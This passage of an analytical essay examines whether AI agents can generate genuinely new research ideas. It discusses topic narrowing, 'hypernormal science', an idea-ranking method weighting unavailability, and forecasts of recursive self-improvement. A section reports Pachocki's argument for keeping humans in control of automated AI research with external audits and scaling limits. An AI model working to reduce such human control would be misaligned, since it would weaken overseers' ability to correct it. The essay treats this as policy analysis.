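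The study also compares people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. Productive scientists may have adopted it sooner, in which case AI didn't cause the whole threefold difference. AI may not have caused all of the narrowing either, since it may have spread first in fields where people were already working on the same few questions.

Even if AI caused all of the narrowing in research topics, the number of unusual projects doesn't have to fall. Suppose a field tests 100 ideas a year and 10 of them are unfashionable. If AI lets it test 300 ideas but halves the unfashionable share to 5 per cent, it tests 15 unfashionable ones. The number rises whenever total output grows by a larger factor than the unfashionable share shrinks. This helps only if people have time to notice those 15 among the other 285.

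### Prediction without new concepts

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* raises a deeper objection than lack of variety, which is that most machine learning programs learn to predict data people have already divided into categories, while a new scientific theory often needs different categories. The essay warns of "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of questions.

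Its main example is cholera in nineteenth-century London. Contaminated water from the Thames caused the disease, but William Farr, a physician, blamed bad air. He correctly observed that more people died in low-lying districts, where he thought the bad air collected. According to the essay, an AI trained on Farr's records could have made useful predictions about which districts were in danger without discovering that the water was the cause.

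The history gives some reason for optimism, though. John Snow, the doctor who argued that water spread cholera, used addresses from Farr's own register of deaths to compare households that bought water from different companies. Records made with one theory in mind can therefore support another if someone collects the missing information. An agent can collect it, unlike a program that only predicts, but the shadow evaluations suggest we should doubt that it would look for it unprompted.

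The essay also describes the Automated Mathematician, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s. It combined simple concepts, kept the combinations that seemed interesting and reportedly rediscovered prime numbers. Many of its discoveries later turned out to be implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into the program. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are much stronger evidence of originality because specialists had failed to find them, but the proofs mostly answered questions that people had already stated.

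### Searching where researchers don't look

Artiles and colleagues respond to the narrowness they found by changing how a program chooses ideas. They trained one small model to judge whether a combination of concepts is coherent, based on which concepts appear together in papers. Another model judges whether existing researchers would be likely to propose the combination, given what they have published. The program then ranks every possible combination by

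(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

with both qualities measured in standard deviations above the average. Suppose one combination scores 2 for coherence and 0 for unavailability, and another scores 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 0 the familiar one wins by 2 to 0.5. With β = 0.7, the value they chose, the unfamiliar one wins by 1.2 to 0.6. A language model then turns the chosen concepts into a proposal.

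The 300 best combinations had a Vendi score of 225, well above Claude's and Gemini's. Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated ten ideas from each source, and gave the unfamiliar ideas and Claude's the same average quality rating, 4.03. But they also rated random combinations slightly higher than Gemini's ideas, at 3.75 against 3.68. Either random ideas are surprisingly good, or Claude, which wrote all the proposals, can make nearly any idea sound reasonable.

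Artiles and colleagues also checked the rankings against later research. Using only papers from before 2025, they ranked 1.14 million combinations and looked for the top 10,000 in papers from 2025. With β = 0.4, they found 40 combinations whose three concepts had never appeared together before, compared with about 12 expected by chance. With β = 0.9, they found none. The test was a success for moderate settings, but it can't validate the strangest ideas, because any idea published within a year was evidently available to somebody.

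The method's developers acknowledge that it can only recombine concepts already in the literature. It could have proposed a Transformer made mostly of attention, but only after someone else had invented attention. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells this kind of research tool.

### Cheap experiments and distant fields

Language models will probably help other approaches to AI, even if the models' own ideas are conventional. Unfashionable ideas often go untested because nobody will pay for months of programming. Coding agents reduce that cost, and they don't need to be inventive when a person supplies the idea.

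In one small example, a language model helped people explore an approach that doesn't use one. Claude helped two developers with code and research for AlexNot, a program for solving ARC-AGI puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* how AlexNot searches for short programs that explain each puzzle's examples. It solved 13.3 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 test at $0.000035 per puzzle.

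The result is self-published and far from the frontier, and Case and Danger don't propose giving up neural networks. They combined AlexNot with a neural system, and the combination scored 31.5 per cent on a contest leaderboard. The example also shows the limit of this reply, because AlexNot runs in 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. Showing that a new architecture can rival the Transformer might take thousands of chips, and agents don't make those chips much cheaper.

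Models can also connect fields that few people know equally well. The clearest case is OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, which applied algebraic number theory to a problem in geometry. A model is trained on the literature of both fields, whereas a human specialist in one may never have had a reason to study the other. This suggests that models' tendency to propose familiar ideas doesn't permanently limit what they can find. Mathematicians could also determine whether the disproof was right, an advantage that most cross-disciplinary ideas in AI lack.

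Finally, a system that invents nothing itself could still help researchers invent faster. If a researcher spends most of the week fixing code and agents take over that work, the researcher has more time to think about a new design. But the researcher has to use the time that way. An engineer with sixteen agents running small improvements may instead spend the whole week checking their results.

### What laboratories should delegate and what they should fund

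Pachocki wants laboratories to direct automated research towards alignment and monitoring, and to keep people involved in improving models. He would also limit scaling to what developers can show is safe, and have outside auditors enforce the limit. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared rules exist.

Pachocki's reason for keeping people involved is control. OpenAI's research staff, describing their own work, gave a different reason, which was that people were still better at choosing directions. Both reasons support keeping people involved for now, but the second will no longer apply if agents become better at choosing directions. A laboratory that relies only on that reason will then remove people just when Pachocki thinks human control will matter most.

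Artiles and colleagues recommend judging AI research systems partly by how many coherent ideas they produce that people would be unlikely to have. They would use small, specialised models to choose which ideas to combine and language models to develop the combinations. They also suggest checking whether each proposal is feasible before using computing power on it. Asimov Press goes further, proposing AI built specifically to devise new concepts. That is a reasonable aim, but success would be much harder to measure than it is for prediction.

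LeCun argues that the field has become a "monoculture" of similar systems and needs new paradigms (Observer). Investors have started to act on this view, giving AMI Labs $1.03 billion and Safe Superintelligence $3 billion. These sums are large for young companies but small compared with what the leading AI companies spend. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so AMI Labs' money would have covered less than ten days of that spending.

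That may be enough if a new approach shows its advantage in small experiments. If it needs as much scale as language models did, private investors may lose patience before the advantage appears. Leading laboratories can afford to test such ideas, and several, including Google DeepMind, are working on world models, according to the newsletter Transformer. But Brockman's account of Sora shows that even OpenAI finds it hard to support two branches of technology at once.

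LeCun and other speakers in Seoul suggested a different approach for countries that can't outspend American companies. Jo reports that they advised South Korea to put AI into factories, ships and machinery, where the country already has expertise. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) describes a related project, Tapestry, which uses federated learning to train a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Factories could contribute data about the physical world that no text contains. Some of the speakers run companies in this business, so their advice also serves their interests.

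### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Forecasts of rapid self-improvement usually assume that it will come from language models. Pachocki writes that he has "a strong expectation", based on OpenAI's internal results, that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If he is wrong and language models level off, agents will keep getting better at improving a technology that has little room left to improve, until somebody finds a different one.

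The less confident someone is that language models are the route to rapid self-improvement, the more their forecast depends on whether agents can help find an alternative. As an invented example, suppose the chance of rapid self-improvement within ten years is 70 per cent if language models are the route. If they aren't, suppose it is 30 per cent if agents help find the alternative and 10 per cent if they don't. Someone 90 per cent confident in language models would forecast 66 per cent if agents help and 64 per cent if they don't. Someone 10 per cent confident would forecast 34 per cent if agents help and 16 per cent if they don't.

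How useful agents are as researchers therefore matters most to the sceptics. Someone who agrees with LeCun about the route should perhaps double their forecast if agents prove good at helping people explore other designs, but anyone on Brockman's side can almost ignore the question. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually in many separate fields, without a sudden leap to something that could dominate people (iNews24). But his exception for mathematics and software weakens this argument, because those fields are where a sudden acceleration of AI research would begin.

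Researchers can doubt scaling without thinking that advanced AI is far off. In November 2025, Sutskever thought the field needed new ideas but still expected an AI that learns as well as a person within five to 20 years, according to *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on AI’s future* (Stephen's Lighthouse, 2025).
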